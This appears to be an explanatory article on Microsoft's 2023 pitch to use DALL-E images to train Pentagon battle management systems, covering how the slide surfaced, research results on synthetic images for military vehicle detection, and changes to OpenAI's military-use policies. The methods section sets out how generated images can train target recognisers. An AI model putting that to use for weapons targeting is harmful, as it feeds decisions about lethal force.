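# Microsoft's 2023 proposal that the Pentagon use DALL-E images to train battle management systems

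## What the slide said and how it became public

On 17 October 2023, Nehemiah Kuhns, a technology specialist at Microsoft, spoke to a US Defense Department training course in Los Angeles about how the military could use AI models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His ninth slide included a one-line proposal to use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make images for training battle management systems, the software that shows commanders what is happening in a fight and helps them coordinate forces and fire. At the time, OpenAI's published rules banned "military and warfare" uses, a ban the company dropped in January 2024. The slide became public on 10 April 2024, when The Intercept published *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* and Jack Poulson published a longer investigation, *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*.

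Microsoft, OpenAI, outside critics and the Pentagon (the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) have disagreed about whether the idea would work, whether OpenAI's rules prohibited it, and whose rules applied when Microsoft was the seller. These disagreements all stem from about a dozen words on the slide.

### Microsoft as seller of OpenAI's models

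DALL-E was a family of models that turned a written description into an image. Kuhns's deck illustrated it with the prompt "A white Siamese cat". Newer image models have since replaced it. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the day developers would lose access to DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and Notebookcheck reported that August that the last version in ChatGPT was also being removed.

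In 2023 a government customer could get DALL-E through Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models under its own contracts. Microsoft had opened the service as a limited preview in November 2021. CDOTrends' *Microsoft Brings New OpenAI Models to Azure* (2023) listed DALL-E 2 among the models available by February 2023, though businesses still had to apply for access. DALL-E 3 was not added until November 2023, as a preview, according to TechTarget. Kuhns wrote of "the DALL-E models" without giving a version, but the version he could sell that October was almost certainly DALL-E 2.

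Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI. The Intercept reported that it invested $10 billion in 2023, and Poulson gave the reported total as $13 billion. Kuhns was therefore pitching OpenAI's invention as part of a Microsoft service, and Microsoft stood to gain from both the sale and OpenAI's growth. OpenAI told The Intercept that it had no part in the presentation.

### Battle management systems

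The Intercept defined a battle management system as command-and-control software that gives military leaders an overview of a combat situation, so that they can coordinate such things as artillery fire, troop movements and the identification of targets for airstrikes. The Pentagon's own vocabulary is a little narrower. Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces. Battle management is one part of it, the running of activities in the field on the basis of those commands, as GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) explains. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

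The obvious American example is the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, or ABMS. It began as a replacement for the E-3 AWACS, the aircraft that directs air combat. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)* (2022) describes a broader plan to let Air Force and Space Force systems share data through the cloud, with AI to speed up decisions. ABMS is hard to categorize. In 2021, General David Allvin, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, considered whether it was software, hardware, infrastructure or policy and concluded that it was all of them.

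ABMS is the Air Force's share of a wider Pentagon project, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which aims to connect American forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The Pentagon added "Combined" to the name in 2023 to include allied countries. GAO stresses that JADC2 is a concept for guiding investment, not a single system. One problem it addresses is that analysts in operations centres read data off several displays and enter it by hand into another system, which the military calls "swivel chair" work.

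Nine months before Kuhns spoke, GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) found that the Air Force had not yet delivered any ABMS capability. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Advanced Battle Management System* (2025) describes a division building a data network to link sensors, systems and weapons. In July 2026, the Air Force was still looking for companies to help it tag ABMS data with AI, according to *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors for AI* (Host, 2026).

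Poulson thinks the slide referred to JADC2, and cites the name of the Air Force's programme, ABMS, as evidence. That is plausible, since Kuhns worked on Microsoft's business with the Air Force and Space Force. But the slide has "battle management systems" in the plural and names no programme, and the phrase is generic in the military. It is also unclear what training a data network on pictures would mean. The line appeared under the heading "Advanced Computer Vision Training", which refers to software that recognises what is in an image. The Intercept inferred that Microsoft meant synthetic training data, meaning artificial pictures from which the recognition part of a larger system could learn to spot, say, a landing strip or a column of tanks. That is the most sensible reading, though it remains an inference.

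### The course and the deck

Kuhns was speaking to an "AI Literacy" course that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office offered through Tradewinds, its programme for acquiring software. Tradewinds' *AI Literacy* page describes training for government staff who work on buying and using AI. Alia-Novobilski's *AI Literacy Course trains digital experts for the future*, an Air Force account, describes an earlier session in Dayton, Ohio, in June 2023. Over four days, more than 40 people from the Department of the Air Force studied subjects such as problem solving and the risks of large language models, and heard about the work of companies including NVIDIA and Scale AI.

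The Space Force hosted the October session at Los Angeles Air Force Base. According to The Intercept, both Microsoft and OpenAI had presentations there. This is a little awkward for OpenAI, but it is compatible with the company's statement that it had held no conversations with US defence agencies about the uses on Microsoft's slide. A welcome slide from the day before Kuhns's talk answered "Why should we care?" with "We have to kill bad guys," which was blunter than anything Microsoft showed.

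Microsoft's deck, "Generative AI with DoD Data", has fifteen slides, and most of it is an ordinary sales talk. It includes a chart of how fast ChatGPT reached 100 million users, a map of Azure's products, a place for a live demonstration and a page on Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's new group on generative AI. The Intercept pointed out that the group's mission commander, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, is listed as a contact at the end. The listing is evidence that Microsoft wanted its audience to know about the task force, but not that Lugo had approved the contents.

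The ninth slide is titled "Federal Use Cases", with the heading "Common uses across Defense, Health, Finance, Research and Enforcement". It lists a dozen uses in four groups. Nearly all are routine, such as drafting reports, answering citizens' questions, predicting when machinery will need maintenance, and documenting old code. Two involve DALL-E. The first is "Using the DALL-E models to create images to train battle management systems." The second, right beside it, is to create images of moorings and piers in need of repair to train an inspection application. The two uses share the same method and differ only in the purpose of the finished software.

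Another line on the slide, which drew attention later, offers Azure OpenAI for analysing images and video "for surveillance and security purposes", as well as for scientific research. This line does not concern DALL-E, which generated images rather than analysing them, but Poulson reported it together with the DALL-E line. OpenAI told him it had no evidence that its models had been used this way.

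The deck contains no further information about the battle management idea, such as what the pictures would show, how many a system would need, which recognition software would be trained on them, or whether anyone had tried it. It also includes no price or mention of a contract. Kuhns may have said more during the talk, but neither The Intercept nor Poulson reported a recording or transcript of it.

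The eleventh slide bears on how far anyone could have taken the idea that autumn. Azure OpenAI then ran in Microsoft's commercial cloud, with protections at Impact Level 2 on the Pentagon's scale for how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Pentagon's information technology agency, DISA, limits Level 2 to data cleared for public release and some other unclassified data whose disclosure would do limited harm. Mission data from military operations needs at least Level 4, as does "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard. Classified information up to Secret needs Level 6. The DISA guide is a later edition than the one in force in 2023, but Microsoft's *DoD IL2 overview*, which draws on an earlier edition, also excludes controlled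 information from Level 2.

A service member could probably have asked DALL-E for a generic aerial view of a runway without breaking the data rules, since the prompt would reveal nothing sensitive. Entering drone footage from an operation, or a description of a real target, probably would have broken them. The talk was about generative AI "with DoD Data", but the service on sale could accept very little of the data that a battle management system handles. Microsoft tentatively planned to bring the service to its government cloud regions "by EOY23", the end of 2023, and invited anyone with needs at Level 6 or above to get in touch.

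### How the files came to light

Alethia Labs, a nonprofit consultancy that ran the course for the Pentagon's AI office, had posted the deck on its own website, where Google indexed it. Poulson found slide decks, agendas, training documents and photographs from nine events there, along with assessments of the "digital footprint" of 47 people who had attended the Dayton session.

Poulson found the slides by accident while using Google to look into Accrete, a defence contractor, and its relationship with a company that sells Chinese corporate records. Accrete had presented at an AI Literacy session for US Special Operations Command in Tampa in March 2024, and Accrete's own slides were in the same cache. Poulson does not date the search, but it was probably in the few weeks between that session and publication.

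Alethia Labs did not respond to Poulson or The Intercept, but it took the files down after Poulson contacted it. A Pentagon spokesperson told Poulson that the documents came mainly from one of its training courses, that participants had received links to them for later use, and that the storage method had "made the materials accessible via internet search engines". The spokesperson said the AI office was working with the course provider to fix this. Another Pentagon spokesman, Tim Gorman, told The Intercept that the office educates staff about data and AI and about applying commercial technology to defence missions, but he did not answer specific questions about Microsoft's presentation. The course continued, and Herzog's *ACC makes strides with Artificial Intelligence literacy* reports that Air Combat Command held a two-day version that August.

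### "Battlefield tool", "common" and "potential"

The Intercept's headline called DALL-E a "Battlefield Tool", and Quartz repeated the phrase in its follow-up. The phrase overstates what the slide proposed. DALL-E would have generated images beforehand for engineers to train other software with, and commanders would have used that software in combat. A reader who saw only the headline might picture soldiers generating images under fire. The article's opening sentence is more accurate, describing DALL-E as helping the Pentagon "build software to execute military operations". Whether the difference matters morally or under OpenAI's rules is a separate question.

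Microsoft acknowledged the pitch but told The Intercept that it had not begun using DALL-E to train the Pentagon's battlefield software. It described the line on the slide as an example of "potential use cases", informed by "conversations with customers on the art of the possible with generative AI". The Intercept reported that the slide used the word "common", not "potential", and that Microsoft did not explain the discrepancy.

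"Common uses across Defense, Health, Finance" and so on could mean uses that these fields share, rather than uses that are already widespread, though Microsoft did not offer that explanation. This charitable reading fits chatbots and report drafting but fits battle management poorly, since health and finance agencies do not do it. More likely, someone wrote a loose heading over a mixed list. Either way, "common" is poor evidence that the military was already using DALL-E like this, and no other evidence of such use has come out of the deck. The remark about customers suggests that the idea came partly from talks with people in government, though Microsoft did not say which ones.

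### The order of events

Some accounts get the sequence wrong, including one by The Intercept, which broke the story. Its October 2024 article *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* placed Microsoft's pitch "In April", in a passage on what followed OpenAI's policy change that year. This wrongly implies that Microsoft made its proposal after OpenAI had dropped the ban.

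The talk took place in October 2023, and the report came out in April 2024. Poulson gives the exact day of the talk, and The Intercept's first article gives the month. The deck also points to the earlier date, because it mentions tentative plans for the end of 2023, which Microsoft would be unlikely to present in April 2024. Kuhns made the proposal about three months before OpenAI removed its ban.

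| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | Kuhns presents "Generative AI with DoD Data" at Los Angeles Air Force Base |
| November 2023 | Microsoft adds DALL-E 3 to Azure OpenAI as a preview |
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses |
| 5–7 March 2024 | Special Operations Command staff attend the AI Literacy session in Tampa at which Accrete presents |
| 10 April 2024 | The Intercept and Poulson report the slide |

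## Whether DALL-E images could have trained such a system

DALL-E images could probably have trained such a system, but only alongside real photographs. In several experiments since 2022, generated pictures have improved image-recognition software when researchers mixed them with a small number of real ones, but they have mostly done much worse alone. The experiments closest to Microsoft's idea used other image generators, and none connected the recognition software to a battle management system. The exact proposal is also hard to test now that OpenAI has retired DALL-E for developers.

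### From prompt to map

The slide gives no method, so the steps below are inferred from how people normally build image recognisers. An engineer would pick a target that is hard to photograph, such as a column of tanks seen from a drone in fog, and use DALL-E to generate hundreds or thousands of pictures of it. Someone would discard the bad ones and label the rest, usually by drawing a box around each tank and recording what it is. The recogniser would then predict where the tanks are in each picture, and the training software would adjust it to reduce the difference between its predictions and the boxes. The engineer would test it on real photographs not used in training. In service, it would scan real imagery and send its detections to the battle management system, which would put them on the commander's map.

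DALL-E's images are hard to label because a picture of a tank comes without the tank's coordinates. In *DALL-E for Detection*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2022) solved this by generating objects on plain backgrounds, cutting them out automatically and pasting them onto generated scenes at positions set by their software. Other teams generate the whole scene and use a separate recognition model to draw boxes around the objects, sometimes with a person checking.

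The Pentagon already found labelling difficult with real images. Captain Lugo, the head of the generative AI task force mentioned in Microsoft's deck, called it "a huge gap across the department" at a Washington think tank in March 2024. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), his office had set up a shared labelling service for programmes in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard. Poulson found that in another deck from the leak that exposed Microsoft's slide, the contractor Scale AI said its 300 labelling specialists in St. Louis produced 35,000 annotations of ordinary imagery and 20,000 of radar imagery a week for the military and intelligence agencies.

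It is also possible that Microsoft had military exercises in mind. Its sales article *Informing defense missions with Microsoft Azure OpenAI Service* mentions synthetic satellite imagery and "immersive virtual environments for training and testing". These would suit a command post rehearsing a battle, but this interpretation doesn't fit a heading about computer vision.

### The chalk map in Milwaukee

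On 29 August 2023, seven weeks before the Los Angeles talk, Microsoft showed the Air Force a different way to combine DALL-E with image recognition. In a keynote at an Air Force technology conference, Microsoft executive Jason Zander asked DALL-E 2 for an aerial view of a chalk map of the United States with each state in a different colour. He gave the third result to RAIC, an image-search tool made by a startup called Synthetaic. RAIC used it as a template to find real chalk maps in aerial photographs of Milwaukee, including one on an elementary school playground. Synthetaic's Corey Jaskolski had earlier used a hand drawing in the same way to find the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023.

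Zander's demonstration used a DALL-E image as a search query, not as training data. A bad query affects only one search, and the person looking at the results will probably notice, whereas bad training data affects every search the recogniser makes afterwards. The demonstration did show that a generated picture can resemble a real object closely enough for software to match the two. But a chalk map of the United States is an easy target because it is flat, brightly coloured and always has the same outline.

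Microsoft told Poulson that the school was only an illustration of what was possible. OpenAI said it had clear policies against compromising people's privacy and would not be comfortable with its technology being used to monitor elementary schools in a military context. Kuhns discussed the demonstration on a podcast that September, so he knew of it before he gave his own talk.

### The case for generated images

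Armies lack photographs of many things they want to recognise. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, note that militaries often restrict access to operational imagery, and that photographing vehicles from every angle and distance and in every setting is too expensive or not feasible. Driving tanks into the open to photograph them can also give away a military's intentions, according to *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* by the West Point researchers Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024). The next war may also involve different vehicles and weather from the last one. US Special Operations Command has sought tools for making synthetic visible-light and infrared images to train drones' computer vision, according to IMV Europe's *US seeks synthetic data platform to train drone computer vision*.

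The Intercept reported that Lugo had suggested at the CSIS event that faked images could train drones to recognise what is below them. In CSIS's transcript he speaks more generally, saying that autonomous systems need modelling and simulation and "other synthetic areas", and that his office was making such capabilities available. His remarks support the use of synthetic data, but not of DALL-E in particular. His task force had collected nearly 230 proposed uses of generative AI, most of them for language models. In an interview after the event, for DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, he named three main uses: handling documents, querying data, and writing code or talking to machines.

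Jason Brown, who ran the defence business of the software company Applied Intuition, said at the same event that when a drone fails to recognise something, engineers look for similar scenes in their records, create synthetic versions of them and retrain the software. But "you never do 100 percent synthetic", he said, and engineers must still check the result in live conditions. Brown was talking about simulation, in which engineers know a vehicle's shape and position because they place a 3D model of it in a virtual scene, whereas DALL-E does not guarantee either.

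The argument from scarcity also has a limit, because image generators learn from photographs too. If a missile launcher is so secret that hardly any pictures of it exist, DALL-E's training data probably included none of them, so its images won't be based on the real launcher. If there are thousands of pictures, engineers can train the system on those. Generated images are most useful when a few real photographs exist, or when the vehicle is common but the setting is rare. Even then, engineers have to set aside some of their scarce real photographs to test the system.

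### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, a machine learning safety engineer who had previously contracted with OpenAI, doubted that the idea would work. She told The Intercept that each additional round of training on AI-generated content makes a model less accurate. She also said that DALL-E's images were not close to physical reality, even after extra training on battlefield data. She asked how anyone could rely on these generators to depict a battlefield if they could not draw the right number of fingers.

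Her remark about deterioration sounds like a description of model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Model collapse happens to generators trained in succession. The first learns from real photographs, the second partly or wholly from the first one's pictures, and the third from the second's, and the output gets worse as errors build up. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if no real data is added along the way, while a high enough share of real data keeps the models stable. Researchers still disagree about the remedy. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating real and generated data together only delays collapse.

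In Microsoft's proposal, DALL-E would make pictures and a separate recogniser would learn from them. The recogniser would produce boxes and labels, which nobody would feed back into DALL-E, so DALL-E would not learn from its own output. Model collapse could matter indirectly if a later image generator learned from a web full of generated pictures, but it is not a reason to think a recogniser trained on DALL-E's output in 2023 would have failed.

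There is a more modest version of Khlaaf's claim, that generated pictures can make a recogniser worse. This one is true in some conditions.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Most of these experiments use a score called mAP50, which runs from 0 to 100. A recogniser scores higher for finding the objects in a set of test pictures and lower for making false detections. A detection counts as correct if the recogniser names the right type of object and the area shared by its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

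Despite its title, *DALL-E for Detection* used Stable Diffusion and ruDALL-E rather than OpenAI's model. In its main test, on 20 kinds of everyday object, a recogniser trained on 1,464 real photographs scored 45.5. One trained only on generated pictures scored 43.2, and one trained on generated pictures plus 200 real photographs scored 51.8. The comparison is a little unfair to the real photographs, because Ge and colleagues cut and pasted objects to build 60,000 training pictures for the generated sets but did not do the same with the 1,464 photographs. With 200 real photographs and nothing generated, cutting and pasting alone raised the score from 9.1 to 29.6. One author worked at Microsoft Research, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Army Research Office helped pay for the work, so Microsoft and the Pentagon both had some contact with the idea before Kuhns's talk.

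*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) examines whether real pictures from an image generator's own training data are better for training than the pictures it generates. Before further training, a general image model identified aircraft types with 64.9% accuracy. Training it on 139,000 Stable Diffusion pictures raised this to 68.7%, while training it on the same number of real pictures raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated pictures to match 15,000 real ones. On some other tasks, training on generated pictures reduced accuracy, and adding them to the full set of real aircraft pictures also made the results worse.

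That study best supports Khlaaf's point about physical accuracy. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but generated images of it often showed the wrong engines or wheels. To see whether such mistakes mattered, Geng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to add its typical visual flaws to real photographs. Adding any amount of these flaws reduced accuracy on aircraft. But photographs with quite heavy flaws and the right engines still worked better than fully generated images, so the wrong details probably also reduced accuracy.

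The West Point experiment is the closest to what the slide proposed. Felter, Sustaita and Starling collected 508 real drone-style pictures of tanks, most of them apparently from the war in Ukraine. They had ChatGPT write about 1,000 prompts, ran them through Stable Diffusion, and kept 810 pictures after removing those with obvious errors. They labelled these with an automatic assistant, corrected the labels by hand where necessary, and tested the recogniser on 183 real pictures. Training on a mix of real and generated pictures gave a score of about 70, which they describe as an improvement of roughly 10%. Pictures from a video game engine did slightly better, at about 72, while generated pictures alone did poorly.

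The order of training also mattered. A recogniser trained on generated pictures first and real ones second did almost as well as one trained on the mixture. When the order was reversed, the generated pictures brought no significant improvement, and the researchers think these pictures distorted what the recogniser had already learned. Such distortion is close to what Khlaaf described, but it is avoidable.

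The 2026 study by Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO used a newer generator, FLUX, and the harder task of telling apart 15 types of military vehicle, such as the Leopard tank and the BTR-80 troop carrier. Ready-made generators do not draw specific military vehicles reliably, so the team fine-tuned FLUX for each type on either 8 or 24 real photographs. The team then generated 150 pictures per type, which a second recogniser labelled automatically. The table gives mAP50 scores on 449 real test photographs.

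| Training pictures | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and 3D simulation | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated and 3D simulation | 79.1 | 88.4 |

With 8 real photographs per type, adding 150 generated pictures improved results by 8 points, while adding 16 more real photographs improved them by 20. Generated pictures helped less when the team had more real ones, which is consistent with Geng's finding that they did harm when real pictures were plentiful. Simulation helped more than generation, but it requires a 3D model of each vehicle.

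DALL-E would probably have done worse than FLUX here. The slide does not mention fine-tuning, and the data rules for Azure OpenAI at the time would have kept most operational photographs out of the service anyway. The TNO photographs were mostly close-ups, and FLUX tended to produce frontal views even when prompted for other angles. Views from above are harder to generate. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that ready-made generators do poorly on them because their training data contains too few aerial pictures, and that automatic labels may not match the image when the vehicles are small.

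Physical accuracy matters less than Khlaaf's example of fingers suggests, at least for simple tasks. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, cites several studies in which more variety in the synthetic pictures helped more than greater realism. The West Point team kept some pictures of tanks with no main gun and still saw an improvement. A missing gun may not matter much if the task is to find anything that looks like a tank, but it matters a great deal if the recogniser has to tell a tank from a troop carrier, or one side's tanks from the other's.

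### False alarms

A system can score well on tests and still perform poorly in the field. The TNO test photographs all came from collections of pictures of the 15 vehicles, but most of the ground that a drone photographs has no tank on it.

Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. A drone's imagery consists of 10,000 tiles, and 10 of them show a tank. The recogniser finds 95% of the tanks, or 9.5 on average. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 9,990 empty tiles, which is about 100 alerts. The share of alerts that are real is then

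9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%.

If the false-alarm rate is 2%, the share of alerts that are real falls to about 4.5%. Even if the recogniser found every tank, these figures would barely change. For half the alerts to be real, the recogniser could raise a false alarm on only about one empty tile in a thousand.

An analyst might be happy with the 1% version, which would leave about 110 tiles to check instead of 10,000. But a battle management system that put every alert on a map without review would show more than ten false tanks for each real one.

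Training on generated pictures could raise or lower the recogniser's false-alarm rate. Engineers could use them to show the recogniser things easily mistaken for tanks, such as farm machinery or burnt-out trucks. But Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that a recogniser may learn to rely on quirks of synthetic pictures instead of the object itself. For example, if all the tank pictures in a training set were generated and all the empty ones were real, it could do well in training just by telling generated pictures from real ones. Engineers would need to test it on a large amount of real, mostly empty imagery to find out whether false alarms had become more or less common.

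## Whether OpenAI's rules forbade the proposed use

The rules in force when Kuhns spoke almost certainly forbade the proposed use, since training a battle management system is hard to classify as anything but "military and warfare." It is debatable whether the January 2024 rules forbid it. Since October 2025, whether it is allowed has depended mostly on whether OpenAI approves it. It is also disputed whether any of these rules bound Microsoft's customers.

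### Four versions of the policy

OpenAI's policy in October 2023 prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm, including" weapons development and "military and warfare". Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) quoted the passage in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* three days before OpenAI changed it. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has no entry between 15 February 2023 and 10 January 2024, so the same wording should have applied on the day of the talk.

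The word "including" is ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI counted all military activity as high-risk, even planning a navy's canteen menus, or that it banned military activity only where someone was likely to get hurt. Rivera and colleagues, who used GPT-4 and other models to play rival nations in simulated wargames, decided that their research did not seem to break the policy, mainly because nobody was deploying it in the real world. That is closer to the second reading. The choice hardly matters for battle management, because coordinating artillery fire carries a high risk of physical harm.

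On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced this with a general rule, "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others", and removed the reference to "military and warfare". *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces the full sentence, which gives examples such as developing or using weapons, injuring others and destroying property. Since weapons were only an example, the rule also covered other ways of causing harm, but it did not specify how indirect the harm could be.

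The 29 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) was more specific. It banned "weapons development, procurement, or use" and named conventional weapons. It also banned any use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", and required human review before automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including national security. In a May 2026 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said its policies had "long prohibited" such automation without human review. This somewhat overstates the earlier policy, which gave law enforcement and migration as examples but did not name national security.

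The current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. It keeps the weapons ban and the approval requirement, which now covers law enforcement too. OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to some restrictions after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An exception applies only to that partner and use, and may require written terms. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that express permissions in existing agreements still apply.

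National security customers must also comply with OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published in July 2026. These rule out mass domestic surveillance, decisions to use force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", and uses that evade the law or oversight. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", but systems that automate much of the targeting process, or that bear directly on decisions to use force, get heightened scrutiny. Reviewers are supposed to consider the system's part in targeting, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can manage it effectively. Human judgment does not require a person to decide on every action, but people must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration.

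The November 2026 policy also restricts training other models on OpenAI's output, which is what the slide proposed. But the restriction covers only models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own, so it probably doesn't apply to software that spots tanks for a battle management system.

### Three uses under the four versions

Two easier cases help to show what each version of the policy allowed: the pier-inspection images from the slide's other DALL-E proposal, and an officer's request for a language model to summarise a week of reports on fuel and spare parts. The table gives the most likely result for each, assuming that the policy applies and that the pier belongs to the navy.

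| Version | Battle management images | Pier-inspection images | Logistics summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Forbidden | Forbidden on the broad reading, allowed on the narrow one | Forbidden on the broad reading, allowed on the narrow one |
| 10 January 2024 | Unclear; depends on whether indirect harm counts | Allowed | Allowed |
| 29 October 2025 | Needs approval; forbidden if it counts as weapons development or use | Probably needs approval | Probably needs approval |
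| 20 November 2026 | Needs approval, and possibly an exception to the weapons ban | Probably needs approval | Probably needs approval |

The slide does not identify the owner of the piers. A civilian port could have used the images under all four versions of OpenAI's rules, although the last two would have required human review if the application made high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure, such as closing a pier. It is uncertain whether routine maintenance of a naval pier counts as a "national security purpose".

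The logistics summary is easier to judge because OpenAI has addressed that kind of work. *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security* (OpenAI, 2024) lists better logistics, translation and summarisation among the national security work the company could support, subject to internal review. OpenAI evidently thought that its January 2024 rules allowed such work. The line between logistics and combat is not always clear, however, since a logistics report might cover how many shells an artillery battery has left.

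OpenAI loosened its rules on ordinary military paperwork in January 2024, then tightened them somewhat in October 2025 by requiring approval. For battle management, it has replaced the flat ban of 2023 with case-by-case decisions. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly how it would decide on the use Microsoft proposed.

### What OpenAI said in April 2024

When The Intercept asked about the slide, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeous replied that the company's policies prohibited using its tools to "develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property". That wording dated from January 2024, so it was in force when she replied in April but not at the time of the talk the previous October. Her published statement did not mention the earlier ban or say whether training a battle management system would count as using weapons or injuring others. It therefore left open whether the proposal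 was against the rules at either time.

Poulson wrote that Microsoft had been "pitching violations" of OpenAI's ban. The Intercept was more cautious, writing that the policies "seemingly would have prohibited" a military use of DALL-E. Poulson's description of the proposal is fair, but the policy governed how people used the models, so the violation would have come from making the images, not from proposing them on a slide.

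### Why OpenAI dropped the ban

OpenAI first presented the change as part of an effort to simplify its policy. Its spokesperson Niko Felix said in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, reported that OpenAI had reorganised the whole policy into three lists: rules for everyone, rules for developers, and rules for its store of custom chatbots. Bai described the list for everyone as a rephrasing of the existing restrictions with added examples, and did not mention the removal of the ban.

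The company soon gave a more substantive reason for the change. It was working with the Pentagon's DARPA on tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* quotes a company statement that it "was not clear" whether the old policy, which banned "military" use, would have allowed this work. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, made a similar case at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) quotes her as saying the company had had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought would rule out uses they considered worthwhile. OpenAI had also held early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. She said the company still banned using its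 technology to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people.

This is a good argument for changing the old rule. Finding flaws in open-source software protects hospitals and power companies as well as armies, and a policy needs clarifying if the company that wrote it is unsure whether it allows such work. OpenAI apparently did not settle whether its own DARPA work had been allowed. When The Washington Times (2024) asked OpenAI whether it had violated the rules, the company again said the old policy had been unclear.

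The argument does less to justify removing the whole ban. OpenAI could have kept "warfare" and made an exception for defensive cybersecurity, and help for veterans hardly needed an exception, since veterans have left the armed forces. A defender could answer that any list of exceptions would always leave out some good new uses. But the new wording was not obviously clearer. Felix would not tell The Intercept whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the wording vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it.

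Khlaaf, the engineer who later doubted that DALL-E's images would work, said that the new policy emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law", and pointed out that developing weapons and waging war are often lawful. She was right about the flexibility, but her point about the law goes a little too far, because OpenAI still banned weapons development even when it was legal.

OpenAI's position has changed considerably since Davos in 2024. Makanju's examples then were defensive or medical, whereas the 2026 principles do not categorically exclude offensive military operations. The company calls this "an evolution in our approach" and attributes it partly to changes in AI and in global threats. People who expected the new wording to lead to work closer to combat were broadly right, although this does not show that OpenAI planned to support combat when it dropped the ban.

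### The argument about contribution to harm

The critics The Intercept interviewed made remarks that together form an argument, though they did not set it out step by step. A battle management system directs force, and it does this better when it can better recognize what is on the ground. Whoever supplies the images that improve recognition contributes to what the system does. By this reasoning, OpenAI's technology would have contributed to injury and destruction even if nobody used DALL-E during a battle.

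Battle management systems almost certainly direct force, at least in the loose sense of affecting where it goes, because commanders give orders based partly on what the software shows. The Intercept found an Air Force press release from March 2024 that described a battle management exercise as delivering "lethality at the speed of data". Khlaaf told the outlet that OpenAI might truthfully say its software did not operate weapons, but that using it for military planning or battlefield assessments would still affect "where weapons are deployed or missions are carried out".

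The step about recognition depends on whether the images work as training data. If they do, a wartime example suggests how much faster targeting information can matter. Semafor reported in January 2024 that Ukraine had used software that analyses large amounts of data to alert artillery crews quickly to nearby Russian targets, which greatly increased how fast they could fire. The software did not generate images, but a better recogniser could have the same effect by locating targets sooner.

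Most of the disagreement is about whether making training data for the military counts as contributing to war. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, said OpenAI would be drawing "a spurious distinction" if it separated making synthetic training data from using it in war, because "you're contributing to preparation for warfighting" either way. In January, before the slide became public, she had said that a policy about "weapons" might let OpenAI support military infrastructure as long as it did not develop weapons in a narrow sense. She thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command and control around it.

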